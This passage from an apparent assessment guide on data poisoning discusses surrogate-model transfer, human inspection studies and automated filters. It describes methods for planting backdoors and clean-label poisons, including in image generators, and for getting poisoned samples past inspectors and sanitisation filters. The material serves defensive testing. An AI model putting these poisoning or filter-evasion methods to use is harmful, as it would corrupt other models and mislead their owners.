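The test was also too small to find a moderate difference, because one surrogate would have had to do better in nine of the ten random splits for the result to be significant. The averages could hide an effect of matching the surrogate's complexity to the target's. If simple surrogates work best against simple targets and complex surrogates against complex ones, the two kinds may have the same average over a mixed group of targets. The result therefore doesn't justify using just any surrogate.

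In some of these tests, the surrogate attack did more damage than the white-box attack. This is possible because the comparison uses one particular white-box run, which may stop at a poor local maximum. A white-box adversary could train and use the same surrogate, so the strongest white-box attack would do at least as much damage as the surrogate attack.

In the ridge example, the white-box run that starts at $x = -1$ stops at the lower limit of −3, with a validation loss of 0.109. A surrogate with a penalty of 10 has a gradient of +0.010 at the same starting point, so the sample moves to the upper limit of 3 instead. The target model trained with this sample has a validation loss of 0.376.

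The alignment at the starting point was −1, and the surrogate's first few steps lowered the target model's loss before it began to rise. An alignment measured at one point therefore indicates the effect of small changes there, but may be a poor guide to where a long optimisation ends. Demontis and colleagues averaged their measures over many starting points to get a fairer picture.

In the doctoral thesis *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, Cinà notes that replacing the loss with a smoother one can help in the same way, for example when the original loss has no usable gradient. It therefore makes sense to add one or two strongly regularised surrogates even to a white-box test. If they produce a higher error than the direct attack, the assessor should report that error as the worst case found.

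### Deep networks

The models in these experiments were small, and a surrogate for a deep network can differ from its target in many more ways. Researchers often find that attacks on deep networks lose most of their effect when the target's architecture differs from the surrogate's. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this in their benchmark. The adversary receives a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and uses it to calculate 25 poisoned images. The owner takes a network trained on CIFAR-100, keeps its feature layers fixed and trains a new last layer on 2,500 pictures from CIFAR-10, including the poisoned ones.

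In the white-box test, the owner uses the adversary's exact network. In the black-box test, the owner uses a different architecture, VGG11 or MobileNetV2, and the benchmark averages the results. A second version uses TinyImageNet, with VGG16 as the adversary's network.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, same network | CIFAR-10, other architectures | TinyImageNet, same network | TinyImageNet, other architectures |
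|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

The appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 figures for the first two attacks, but they fall just as clearly, from 16% to 3.5% for feature collision and from 24% to 4.5% for Convex Polytope. Bullseye Polytope's figures are the same in both places. An assessor who ran only the black-box test would have recorded a success rate below 11% for a system that an adversary with the right network could attack successfully 85% or 100% of the time.

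All three attacks arrange the poisoned images around the target case in the feature space of one network. Another architecture computes different features, so the poisoned images may no longer be near the target case. Gradient matching doesn't rely on fixed features, but in the from-scratch test it also did much worse against architectures the adversary didn't know.

Even the black-box figures may be too high for an adversary who knows very little. The surrogate and target models differed in architecture, but all of the CIFAR-10 feature extractors were pretrained on the same CIFAR-100 images.

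### Using several surrogates at once

A poisoned image that works on several networks probably relies less on the quirks of any one of them. An adversary can therefore compute the image by minimising the average loss over an ensemble of surrogates. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared this method with using a single surrogate, with larger poison budgets than in the main benchmark. The table gives the success rates against architectures other than the one in the white-box test.

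| Attack | Surrogates | Budget 2% | Budget 4% | Budget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | One | 7% | 5% | 17% |
| Feature collision | Ensemble | 19.5% | 33% | 69% |
| Convex Polytope | One | 8% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Convex Polytope | Ensemble | 22% | 28% | 37% |

A larger budget raised the success rate with an ensemble but brought little or no improvement with one surrogate, presumably because the extra images had the same weakness as the first ones. When the adversary knew the network, using the ensemble was somewhat less effective than using that network alone. With a budget of 10%, feature collision succeeded 79% of the time with the ensemble and 93% with the known network.

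The paper doesn't specify which architectures the ensembles contained. If they included VGG11 or MobileNetV2, the adversary had a good idea of the target model, and the test was not really black-box. An assessor should keep the target model's architecture out of the ensemble unless the threat statement allows the adversary to know it.

*MetaPoison* used an ensemble of 24 surrogates, all with the same architecture, to cover differences between training runs. Poisoned images calculated on a single surrogate were ineffective, even against models with the same architecture. The success rate rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at around 24.

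*MetaPoison* also tested restarting the surrogates from new random parameters. The attack succeeded in 51% of about 100 training runs without restarts and 60% with them. The paper calls this improvement significant, but a nine-point difference in so few runs could be chance.

### Stronger or weaker surrogates

*MetaPoison* reported much better transfer between architectures than the benchmark did. Images calculated on a network called ResNet20 had a success rate of more than 70% against two other networks. But images calculated on VGG13, one of those two, did much worse against ResNet20. The paper suggests that this may be because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network during training. It recommends that an adversary use the strongest architecture available.

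Guo and Liu recommend nearly the opposite for BlackCard. They prefer a surrogate that performs no better than the target model, reasoning that the target must be able to recognise the features the attack hides in the poisoned image. They also assume that owners choose the best model available, so an adversary can easily find a weaker one. They report that surrogates that performed clearly worse than the target still gave a success rate close to 100%.

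The two attacks are too different for either recommendation to refute the other. BlackCard disguises features of the target case in a poisoned image, while MetaPoison simulates how the image affects training. An assessor can include both a stronger and a weaker surrogate, which takes less effort than predicting which recommendation applies.

MetaPoison tested its attack on Google Cloud AutoML without any knowledge of the model's architecture. The researchers uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog pictures they had poisoned using ResNet20. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds, so the success rate of more than 15% means at least four successes. This is enough to show that the attack can transfer to a commercial service, but not to estimate the rate precisely. Only the model was hidden from the researchers, who knew the whole clean training set because they had supplied it.

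### Newer measurements of transfer

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 add to this evidence, though only one of those discussed here concerns poisoning. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) studies a backdoor attack that can send images with the trigger to several different classes. It reports that on CIFAR-10 the attack still transferred well to a fixed target model when the surrogate's architecture (ResNet18, VGG16 or MobileNetV2) and optimiser (the rule that sets each training step) were varied. The adversary did much better than in the benchmark, but a backdoor adversary can also alter the test input, so the result may not carry over to targeted attacks that leave the target case unchanged.

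For attacks on test inputs, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared surrogates with and without defences against such attacks. On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate matched the target model in having or lacking a defence. Some attacks were exceptions, but a defended surrogate greatly helped those that did best against defended models. Demontis and colleagues found a similar benefit from matching in poisoning. If an owner uses a defence, at least one of the assessor's surrogates should probably have one too.

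A high success rate on the surrogate does not necessarily mean that an attack will transfer well. *RaPA* (2025) describes an attack on test inputs that randomly removes some of the surrogate's parameters during optimisation, so that the result can't depend too much on any of them. A competing method succeeded more often on the surrogate but transferred less well, which the paper interprets as overfitting to the surrogate.

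Surrogate choice can also make transfer look too easy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examined the common practice of testing with a single ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and found that a high transfer rate can result from that choice. The practice may therefore overestimate how well an attack transfers in general. A high rate from one surrogate still shows that the tested system is vulnerable to that attack, but it is weak evidence that the attack would work as well on other systems or from other surrogates.

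### Building the set

The threat statement determines what the surrogates may share with the target model, and the assessor should vary everything else. In the phone maker's statement, the adversary knows the features, the algorithm and its settings, and has about 8,500 apps. The testers can start by collecting several samples of 8,500 apps from the same stores and training a linear SVM on each. If the poisoned apps or the surrogate losses vary greatly from sample to sample, a single failed attack is weak evidence that the target model can withstand poisoning.

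Even when the target's settings are known, the testers need to check that the surrogate is regularised as strongly as the target. An SVM usually adds up the errors on its training samples instead of averaging them. If the surrogate is trained on a tenth of the apps, its total error is about a tenth as large relative to the penalty, so the same settings regularise it about ten times as strongly. An adversary who understood this would give the errors ten times as much weight, and the testers should try that setting as well as the owner's. They could also add a much more strongly regularised surrogate, in case a smoother loss leads to more effective poisoned apps.

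If the adversary doesn't know the algorithm, the set of surrogates needs more variety. For an image classifier, this might mean three or four architectures from different families, trained from several random starts, with and without data augmentation. The testers can attack through each surrogate separately and then through the ensemble. They should not use the target model to select the surrogate best aligned with it, because the adversary couldn't.

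The assessor should report the success rate for each surrogate, the average across surrogates, and the share of target cases in which the attack succeeds with at least one surrogate. The average suits an adversary who has a single attempt and picks a surrogate at random. If three surrogates give success rates of 5%, 10% and 40%, that adversary can expect about 18%, although one who happens to pick the best gets 40%. If the owner retrains every month on new data, the share of cases is the better measure, because an adversary can try a different surrogate each time.

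### Finding out why transfer failed

The simplest check is to test the poisoned samples on a second surrogate of the same kind, trained on different data from a new random initialisation. If they fail there too, they probably depend on features specific to the first surrogate, and their failure on the target model is no evidence that the target is safe. Using an ensemble of surrogates or stronger regularisation may help the samples transfer.

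If the samples pass this check, the assessor can compare the transfer result with that of a white-box attack on the target model. The first column below is for surrogates retrained with the poisoned samples.

| Success on retrained surrogates | Success on target model through surrogate | White-box success on target model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | The optimisation failed on the surrogate |
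| High | Low | High | The surrogate is a poor match, so the model may be safe only while its details stay secret |
| High | Low | Low | The target model may resist the attack, or the white-box attack is also weak |
| High | High | Low | The white-box attack stopped at a poor solution |

In the benchmark, Bullseye Polytope had high white-box success but transferred poorly. So did StingRay on the malware classifier when the adversary knew only 20% of the features. When a test gives this result, the assessor should look for better surrogates that the threat statement still allows. If none of them works, the owner can say that the model withstood this adversary with these surrogates, but an adversary who learns the architecture or the missing features may do much better.

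For linear models, the assessor can also calculate the gradient alignment, which takes little computation because it doesn't require an attack. The adversary can't do this without the target model, but the assessor only needs the value to explain a result. As a baseline, two random directions in a space with $d$ features typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, or 0.04 for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. An alignment of 0.3 would be far better than chance, although it gives only about a third of the white-box damage. If alignment is high and the attack still does little damage, the target model's gradient is probably small, or the linear approximation has failed.

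## Testing whether an expert would notice

Poisoned samples that succeed in a transfer test can't affect the real model if someone removes them before training. Owners often rely on the staff who label the data, or on specialists who review part of it, to do this. An assessor therefore needs the miss rate, the share of poisoned samples that an inspector passes as clean. An inspector who flags nearly everything misses little, so the assessor also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of clean samples that the inspector flags.

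### What the inspector sees and what the model adds up

Someone checking a picture labelled "dog" looks for a dog. Making each pixel slightly brighter or darker doesn't change what the picture shows, so the label still fits. But the model calculates its output from every pixel value, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large change in that output.

The sum is easiest to see in a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Suppose the adversary may change each of the $d$ inputs by at most $\varepsilon$. To raise the output as much as possible, they increase every input that has a positive weight and decrease every input that has a negative one. The output then rises by

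$$\Delta f = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, d\, \bar w ,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average size of the weights.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. If the values run from 0 to 1 and the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing one value by the maximum allowed 8/255 adds only about 0.0003 to the output. Changing all the values by that amount adds 0.96, enough to turn an output of −0.5 into +0.46. Changing a single value from black to white would add only 0.01.

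Random changes of the same size would probably look much the same to a person, but their effects on the output would mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, the output would typically move by about 0.017. An inspector might notice faint noise in a picture but couldn't tell from looking whether it was harmless.

Small changes to a poisoned sample add up in the same way, with the poisoning gradient in place of the weights. The inspector sees only the sample, not how the model would change after training on it.

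The limit in the threat statement also affects what the changes look like. For attacks on test inputs, Demontis and colleagues note that limiting the Euclidean length of the change, or the change to each pixel, produces slight changes everywhere, which look like faint blurring. Limiting the total change concentrates it in a few pixels, which stand out like grains of salt and pepper.

### Why changes made against simple models are easier to see

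To raise the linear model's output by 1, the adversary must change each input by $1/(d\,\bar w)$. The table gives this change on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

| Inputs | Average size of the weights | Change needed in each input |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.01 | 8 |
| 3,072 | 0.002 | 42 |
| 784 | 0.01 | 33 |
| 784 | 0.002 | 163 |

Stronger regularisation makes the weights smaller, so the adversary has to change each input more. A change of 8 may go unnoticed, but a change of 163 would visibly spoil the image. Regularisation also tends to shrink the poisoning gradient, so poisoned samples tend to need larger changes too.

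This fits the results of Demontis and colleagues, whose poisoned digits were visibly distorted only when calculated against the low-complexity SVM. They found the same with photographs of faces. They add that a complex model's loss has local maxima close to the starting point, so the optimisation stops after changing the sample only slightly. The faint changes therefore partly reflect where the optimisation stopped. An adversary attacking a simple model could also stop early, but would do less damage.

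The researchers made this comparison by looking at the images themselves, not by running a test with inspectors. It also covers only the pixels, and a barely altered 8 would still stand out if it were labeled 9.

Regularisation and inspection can support each other as defences. Against a strongly regularised model, the adversary may have to choose between a poisoned sample that has little effect and one that people can spot. Inspection is likely to help least with weakly regularised models that have many inputs, including many deep networks.

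### A test with 48 inspectors

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how well people find poisoned images, in response to a common view that human supervision is the last line of defence against poisoning. They prepared 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned the same 100 images in each, using a different attack for every dataset. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each dataset. Each inspector saw only one dataset, so none could learn from an earlier one. A web page showed each image with its label, and the inspector decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

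| What the adversary changed | Attacks | Inspectors | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 1 | 3 | 8.33% |
| The label and the image | 10 | 30 | 10.8% |
| Only the image | 5 | 15 | Over 86% |

The inspectors also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. Someone flagging images at random at that rate would miss about 91% of the poisoned ones, so the inspectors did little better than chance when the labels were correct.

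The inspectors seem to have relied mainly on the labels. All ten attacks that changed both label and image were backdoor attacks, and some of their triggers were easy to see, such as a small patch or a watermark. Yet the inspectors missed slightly more of these images than of images that had only a wrong label, so the triggers don't appear to have helped them.

If the owner of one of these datasets deleted every flagged image, about 818 of the 900 clean images would remain. If the adversary had changed only labels, about 8 poisoned images would also remain, and the poisoned share would fall from 10% to 1%. If the adversary had changed only images, 86 poisoned images would remain, and the share would fall only to 9.5%. Images that people have checked may therefore be nearly as contaminated as the original data, which is a problem for automated filters that need a set of trusted samples.

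Some of these figures rest on little data. The 8.33% comes from three people who looked at one dataset, and corresponds to 25 misses in 300 judgments. The figure of over 86% comes from 15 people but is an average over five backdoor attacks, three of which were versions of Narcissus, an attack several of the same researchers had developed.

None of the five was a targeted attack like Poison Frogs or gradient matching. The basic version of Narcissus could change each pixel by up to 16, while many gradient-matching tests allowed only 8. Poisoned images from those tests might be harder to spot, but the study did not test them. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that some blur is normal, and Zeng and colleagues say the effect of image resolution remains to be studied.

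### Picking one image out of five

An inspector who doesn't flag a poisoned image may have seen the change but not thought it worth reporting. A forced choice avoids this problem by making the inspector name one image as poisoned. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test a backdoor attack on AI-generated training images. The attack alters the internal representation from which the image generator produces the picture, rather than adding the trigger to the finished picture.

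Twenty participants were told what backdoor triggers typically look like, then shown groups of five images, one poisoned and four clean, with 200 groups from each of three datasets. They chose the wrong image 80.22% of the time, compared with 80% for guessing, and the rate ranged from 79.45% to 80.78% across the datasets. If every participant judged every group, as the percentages suggest, there were 4,000 choices per dataset. With that many, even an advantage of a few percentage points over chance should have shown up.

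This is strong evidence that the participants couldn't see the trigger. They knew that each group contained a poisoned image and had four others to compare it with, which is more help than an ordinary inspector gets. When the surrogate had the same architecture as the target model, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on the small CIFAR-10 dataset, 72% on a set of ImageNet pictures and 40% on pictures of cars.

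However, the result may not apply to ordinary photographs. Generated images often contain odd details of their own, and Xiang and colleagues argue that these make a trigger harder to identify. A forced choice also doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which is how many clean images the same people would have flagged if they could flag any number.

### Poisoned speech

Results for audio are less favourable to the adversary. *VENOMAVE* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) poisoned a speech-recognition system so that it would mistake one spoken digit in a chosen recording for another. The attack altered about 25 seconds of audio in a training set of just over four hours and succeeded in 87% of 30 attempts.

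Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether their poisoned recordings still had correct labels by asking 23 English speakers to transcribe them. Each listener heard about 40 poisoned recordings, and a few clean ones to check that they were listening carefully, without being told which had been altered. The listeners wrote down the original digits for 87.08% of the poisoned recordings, so about one in eight sounded like something other than its label. The researchers conclude that their samples are not always clean-label, and that others should run a similar test before claiming that theirs are.

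The listeners would also have made some mistakes on clean recordings. Without the error rate for those, it is unclear how many of the wrong transcriptions the poison caused. The test also doesn't show whether the listeners noticed anything odd, because a person can hear a burst of noise and still write down the right digit.

An expert could probably hear the added noise, because the speech in the altered stretches was on average only about 1.6 times as powerful as the noise. The researchers tried to hide the noise with a model of human hearing, which estimates how loud a sound has to be for people to hear it over the speech. They limited how far the noise could rise above that threshold.

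| How far the noise could exceed the hearing threshold | Success with 25 seconds of poisoned audio | Success with 49 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | – | 0% |
| 20 dB | 0% | 10% |
| 30 dB | 43% | 60% |
| 40 dB | 67% | 73% |
| 50 dB | 80% | 90% |
| No limit | 87% | 83% |

The attack only worked well when the noise could rise far above the threshold. With 25 seconds of audio, a limit of 30 dB halved the success rate. But listeners heard the original digits in 85.00% of those recordings, slightly less often than without a limit. Noise that was inaudible according to the hearing model would therefore probably have been useless to this adversary.

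The two kinds of result are compatible, since whether people can detect poison depends on the attack and the medium. An assessor therefore shouldn't apply one attack's miss rate to another. It is also useful to measure attack success and detectability on the same samples, because an adversary can always make poison harder to notice by weakening it, eventually to the point where it no longer works.

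### A clean label doesn't mean a clean sample

A person who agrees with a sample's label might still notice that someone has altered the sample, or might see the alteration without finding it suspicious.

*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the adversary blends a company's logo into pictures for training an image generator and leaves the captions unchanged. A caption that describes a backpack on a hill is still correct if the backpack now has a logo on it. The logo is visible, but an inspector could look straight at it and see nothing wrong, because real backpacks often have logos.

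This attack relies on repetition. In a preliminary experiment, Jang and colleagues trained a generator on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that didn't mention it. The generator then added the toy to pictures of unrelated scenes, such as a campfire. A logo that appears in many training pictures can likewise turn up in the generator's output without anyone asking for it. Someone checking the training pictures one at a time is unlikely to notice the repetition, but someone who saw a hundred of them side by side might.

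Some harmful samples are unaltered. Nobody had tampered with the shop newsletter that could shift the SVM's boundary, so an inspector looking for signs of tampering would find none.

The owner's options for handling a suspicious sample also depend on whether its label is correct. Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *MEGATRON*, chose a clean-label attack partly because a trainer can counter wrong-label attacks by relabelling the data. Relabelling has no effect on clean-label samples, so the owner has to delete them, which requires someone to recognise that something is wrong with the sample itself.

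### Labelling staff, volunteers and specialists

The inspectors whom Zeng and colleagues call human experts were experts in labelling images. The speech study used English speakers, and the forced-choice study used participants given a short briefing. An owner who relies on radiologists or malware analysts needs to know whether these results apply to those specialists.

For everyday pictures, labelling staff are probably a reasonable substitute for experts, because telling a dog from a ship takes little specialist knowledge. The 91.67% catch rate for changed labels may therefore be close to the best people can do on such small pictures.

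Where labels are difficult to judge, as with diagnoses from X-rays, a radiologist would catch many mistakes that a labelling worker would miss. But radiologists sometimes disagree about a scan, so in borderline cases even a specialist might accept a wrong label or reject a correct one. Both error rates could be higher than they were for pictures of dogs and ships.

Specialist knowledge is less likely to help with tiny pixel changes. A radiologist has learned which patterns indicate disease, and the adversary's changes are meant to leave those patterns as they are. But someone who looks at similar scans every day may know what a particular scanner's noise looks like, and might notice a texture that the scanner couldn't have produced. Giving specialists and labelling staff the same poisoned scans would show how much the specialists' knowledge helps.

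In the phone maker's case, the adversary adds entries to an app's manifest, such as a request to use the camera. A malware analyst can read every entry, so none of the changes are imperceptible. The analyst's decision to object depends on whether the app has a plausible reason for the request, and results on pixel noise are little help in predicting that decision.

An inspector's attention may matter as much as their knowledge. Someone labelling thousands of samples to a deadline will probably look less carefully than a participant in a study about poisoning. Inspectors who know they are looking for poison may also flag more clean samples, as may have happened in Zeng and colleagues' study.

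### What a spot check would find

Many owners can't inspect everything, so they check a random sample. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and an inspector looks at 1,000. For this inspector, the table uses the error rates from Zeng and colleagues' study, with a miss rate of 86% when only the images were altered.

| | Altered images, correct labels | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
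| Poisoned images in the sample | 10 | 10 |
| Poisoned images flagged | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| Clean images flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Share of flagged images that are poisoned | 1.5% | 9% |

With correct labels, there is about a 75% chance that the inspector will flag at least one poisoned image, but it would be mixed in with about 90 false alarms. The total number of flags would not reveal the poisoning either, because it averages 91.3 for a clean dataset and 91.8 for the poisoned one, and typically varies by about 9 through chance alone.

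A second inspector could check the flagged images. If the two inspectors make mistakes independently, about 8 clean images will be flagged twice, but only 0.2 poisoned ones, so the second check clears most of the false alarms but also most of the poisoned images the first inspector caught. If the poisoned images have changed labels, about 8 of them will be flagged twice, as many as the clean ones, and the owner would quickly see that something was wrong. The inspectors' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, since an image that looks odd to one person may look odd to another.

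Inspecting all 50,000 images would hardly help against the altered ones. Deleting every flagged image would remove 70 of the 500 poisoned images and about 4,500 clean ones, which would lower the poisoned share from 1% to 0.95%.

These figures could be optimistic, because the study's datasets were 10% poisoned. If only one image in a hundred were poisoned, inspectors might pay less attention or become less willing to flag anything. A smaller poison budget also makes an inspected sample less likely to contain any poison. Gradient matching needed to poison only 0.05% of the images in its ImageNet test. At that share, a random sample of 1,000 images has about a 39% chance of including at least one poisoned image.

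Knowing where the images came from could make the check more useful. If the owner can find the original of a flagged picture, subtracting one from the other will reveal changes invisible to the eye. This won't work if the adversary created the picture and never published an unaltered version. It also won't help with a sample like the newsletter, which wasn't made by altering an original.

### Designing an inspection test

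An assessor can measure how often the owner's inspectors miss poisoned samples in the owner's data. The samples should be ones that succeeded in the transfer test, since ineffective samples may pass inspection simply because they are harmless. It also makes sense to include samples made with several surrogates, since those made with simple ones may be easier to spot.

The inspectors should be people who would do the job in practice, with their usual tools and time per sample. Neither they nor anyone who talks to them during the test should know which samples are poisoned or how many are. Clean and poisoned samples have to go through the same processing. If the testers save only the poisoned pictures in a new file format, for example, an inspector might notice the compression instead of the poison.

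Some inspectors should do their normal work without a warning about poisoning, while others are told to look for tampering. The difference in how many poisoned samples the two groups catch would show how much a warning could help the owner. Each inspector should answer separately whether the label is right and whether the sample looks altered, then say whether they would keep it. For data like the pictures with logos, the testers could also let the inspectors view many samples side by side.

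Testing with a realistic share of poisoned samples requires many judgments. To measure the miss rate to within about 10 percentage points either way, the testers may need around 100 judgments of poisoned samples. That means 10,000 judgments in all if 1% of the samples are poisoned and 1,000 if 10% are, but inspectors may behave differently at the higher share. One compromise is to estimate the miss rate at the higher share and run a smaller test at the realistic share to see whether inspectors flag clean samples less often. If they do, they are probably missing more poisoned samples too.

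The assessor should report the false-alarm rate and a separate miss rate for each attack, because an average across attacks can hide one that nobody notices. The variation between inspectors is also worth reporting, since judgments from three people are weaker evidence about other inspectors than the same number of judgments from thirty. If the inspectors catch none of 100 poisoned samples, the true catch rate could still be as high as about 3%.

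The phone maker's testers could give malware analysts a mixture of ordinary apps and poisoned ones, which are harmless apps with added manifest entries. The poison budget is 425 apps in 85,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about five poisoned apps. That is too few to measure a rejection rate, so the testers might use 100 poisoned apps among 1,000. If the analysts reject 12% of the poisoned apps and 10% of the ordinary ones, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and the maker should assess its classifier as if all 425 poisoned apps would reach the training set. If they reject 60% of the poisoned apps and 10% of the ordinary ones, inspecting every app could reduce the 425 to about 170. The maker could then repeat the attack with 170 apps to see whether the target case still gets through, though an adversary who expected such losses might submit more apps.

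## Screening the data by machine

Inspectors miss most poisoned images whose labels are correct. Software can use information that people don't have, such as every pixel value and a model's response to each sample. An automated filter scores each training sample by how suspicious it is. The owner can then delete the samples with the highest scores, or keep a small group with the lowest scores as a trusted reference set for another defence.

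### What filters look for

Most filters calculate the score from one of a few signals:

- Distance from the class average. In the spam example, adding the 20% message raises the spam average to 11%. The new message is 9 points from that average, and the other spam is at most 4 points away.
- Unusual directions in feature space. The owner trains a model on the data and finds the direction in which the features of one class vary most. Poisoned images that share a trigger can create such a direction, so images far along it get high scores.
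- Early training loss. A model often learns a trigger faster than it learns what a dog looks like, so a low loss after a few epochs counts as suspicious.
- Influence on the trained model. The filter estimates how much each sample's presence in the training set changes the model's loss on that same sample.

Zeng and colleagues tested these signals on CIFAR-10, along with a fifth, the distance from a typical class image reconstructed from the trained model. They used each signal to pick the 100 dog pictures most likely to be clean. The table shows the share that were actually clean.

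| Method | Cats labelled as dogs | Narcissus | Poison Frogs | Patch backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83% | 90% | 90% | 67% |
| Class average | 92% | 90% | 90% | 63% |
| Reconstructed image | 93% | 0% | 73% | 62% |
| Unusual direction | 83% | 94% | 87% | 76% |
| Early loss | 69% | 82% | 92% | 67% |
| Influence | 72% | 88% | 92% | 70% |

Each of the five did worse than random choice on at least one attack, although some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The reconstructed image did worst. Every picture it selected under the Narcissus attack was poisoned. The model had probably learned the trigger as part of what a dog looks like, so the reconstruction contained it too.

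Loss early in training is an unreliable way to screen data because backdoor samples tend to have a low loss, while mislabelled samples have a high one. A filter that treats high-loss samples as clean will therefore select the mislabelled ones. In a test where 20% of the labels across the whole dataset were wrong, about 90% of the images this filter selected as clean were mislabelled.

The signals can also disappear when the owner trains only the last layers, on top of a fixed, clean network. In tests of this setup described in *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), the model learned one kind of backdoor sample about as fast as clean samples, and another kind more slowly. On a set of road-sign pictures, none of the 5% of training images with the lowest loss were poisoned.

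### One bad sample in the reference set

Many defences learn what clean data looks like from a reference set. Zeng and colleagues tested how well five of them worked when a small part of that set was poisoned. One detector, which looks for unusual frequencies in an image, caught 99.95% of the poisoned images when it had 100 clean reference images. When one of the 100 was poisoned, it caught only 3.11%.

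This is probably because the poisoned images all carried the same kind of patch, so one example labelled as clean was enough to teach the detector that the patch was normal. The other defences tolerated slightly more poisoned images. One method for removing backdoors from trained models cut the attack success rate from 97% to 13% with 1,000 clean reference images, but only to 82% when eight of them were poisoned.

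Ordinary inspection can't make a reference set this pure. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, 100 randomly chosen images have a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image. If inspectors first reject every image that looks suspicious, and make errors at the rates measured for altered images with correct labels, the chance falls only to about 61%.

### Finding a clean subset

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, searches the contaminated data for a small clean subset. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean samples should do badly on poisoned ones. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split that gives the highest loss on the samples left out of training:

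$$\max_{B}\sum_{z\notin B} L(w^*(B),z) \quad\text{such that}\quad w^*(B)\in\arg\min_w\sum_{z\in B}L(w,z).$$

Here $B$ is the part used for training, which must contain at least half of the samples and equal numbers from each class. Trying every split would take too long, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights using gradients. It repeats this with several models and randomly altered copies of the images, then selects the samples with the highest average weights.

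In the spam example, a line fitted to the six original messages has an average loss of 0.07 on them and a loss of 32 on the mislabeled message with 20% sales words. That message would clearly belong outside $B$. But the shop newsletter, with 5% sales words, has a loss of 1, which is also well above average, whether or not an adversary sent it.

Meta-Sift was tested against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and each time selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. It also selected only clean images from datasets of road signs and faces and from subsets of ImageNet. The method needs most of the data to be clean. When half of the samples were poisoned, 12% to 32% of those it selected were poisoned too. Its selections were reliably clean only when they made up no more than about 5% of the dataset, which is enough for a reference set but too little to train a good model.

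Han and colleagues later tested Meta-Sift as a filter by deleting the 1,000 images it ranked lowest from a CIFAR-10 training set with 500 poisoned images. On average, this removed between 24 and 105 of the poisoned images, depending on the attack, compared with 10 for random deletion. An owner who wants to keep nearly all the data therefore can't rely on Meta-Sift's ranking to remove the poison. The result is consistent with the reported 100% precision, because a poisoned image can miss the top 1,000 without falling into the bottom 1,000.

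### Attacks designed to pass the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters against an adversary who expects them. The filters used each sample's distance from its class average, its position along the line between the two class averages, its training loss, its distance to nearby samples and its fit to the main directions in the data. They defeated all the existing attacks the researchers tried. The researchers then designed new attacks to get past all five filters.

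Koh and colleagues had two ideas for getting poisoned samples past a filter. The first was to include the filter's limits in the adversary's optimisation, so that it considers only samples that should pass. The second was to place poisoned samples close together. A single message with 20% sales words is 11 percentage points from its nearest neighbour. Adding another at 20.1% cuts that distance to 0.1 points, so a nearest-neighbour filter would rate both as more ordinary than the original messages, which are one point apart. Koh and colleagues' filter measured the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, so an adversary would need six poisoned messages close together.

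Grouping the poisoned samples doesn't necessarily weaken the attack. For two-class SVMs and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct poisoned samples, one per class and repeated as needed, can achieve anything a more varied set could. This result holds if the filter's limits are fixed and convex, meaning that any point between two permitted samples is also permitted.

In the main experiments, the adversary added 3% poisoned samples and the filter removed 5% of each class. The error of a linear SVM still rose from 3% to 24% on spam emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. These were availability attacks by an adversary who knew the training and test data and could choose the labels. The poisoned samples only had to be valid word counts, not readable emails, so a person might have caught some that the filters missed.

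### How much hiding costs the adversary

A filter can still be useful, because an adversary who has to stay inconspicuous has fewer samples to choose from. In the spam example, if the filter deletes messages with more than 12% sales words, one 12% message isn't enough to get the 5.5% message through, but two are, because they move the boundary to 5.60%. The filter has then only made the spammer send one more message. But if the limit is 9%, no number of 9% messages can move the boundary past 5.33%. A tight enough filter can therefore stop this attack whatever the poison budget, though it would also delete some genuine spam.

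Koh and colleagues' attacks were also less effective on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. For both tasks, earlier work had proved limits on the damage possible when the owner filters data using class averages. The loss filter also caused problems for adversaries who didn't know the target model's loss function or training algorithm.

However, a weak attack can make the filter look more restrictive than it is. In a test on the ones and sevens with 30% poison, one attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers updated the filter's limits during the optimisation, the error rose by 7.5 points. An earlier attack, which used poison to shift the filter, had raised it by 39 points.

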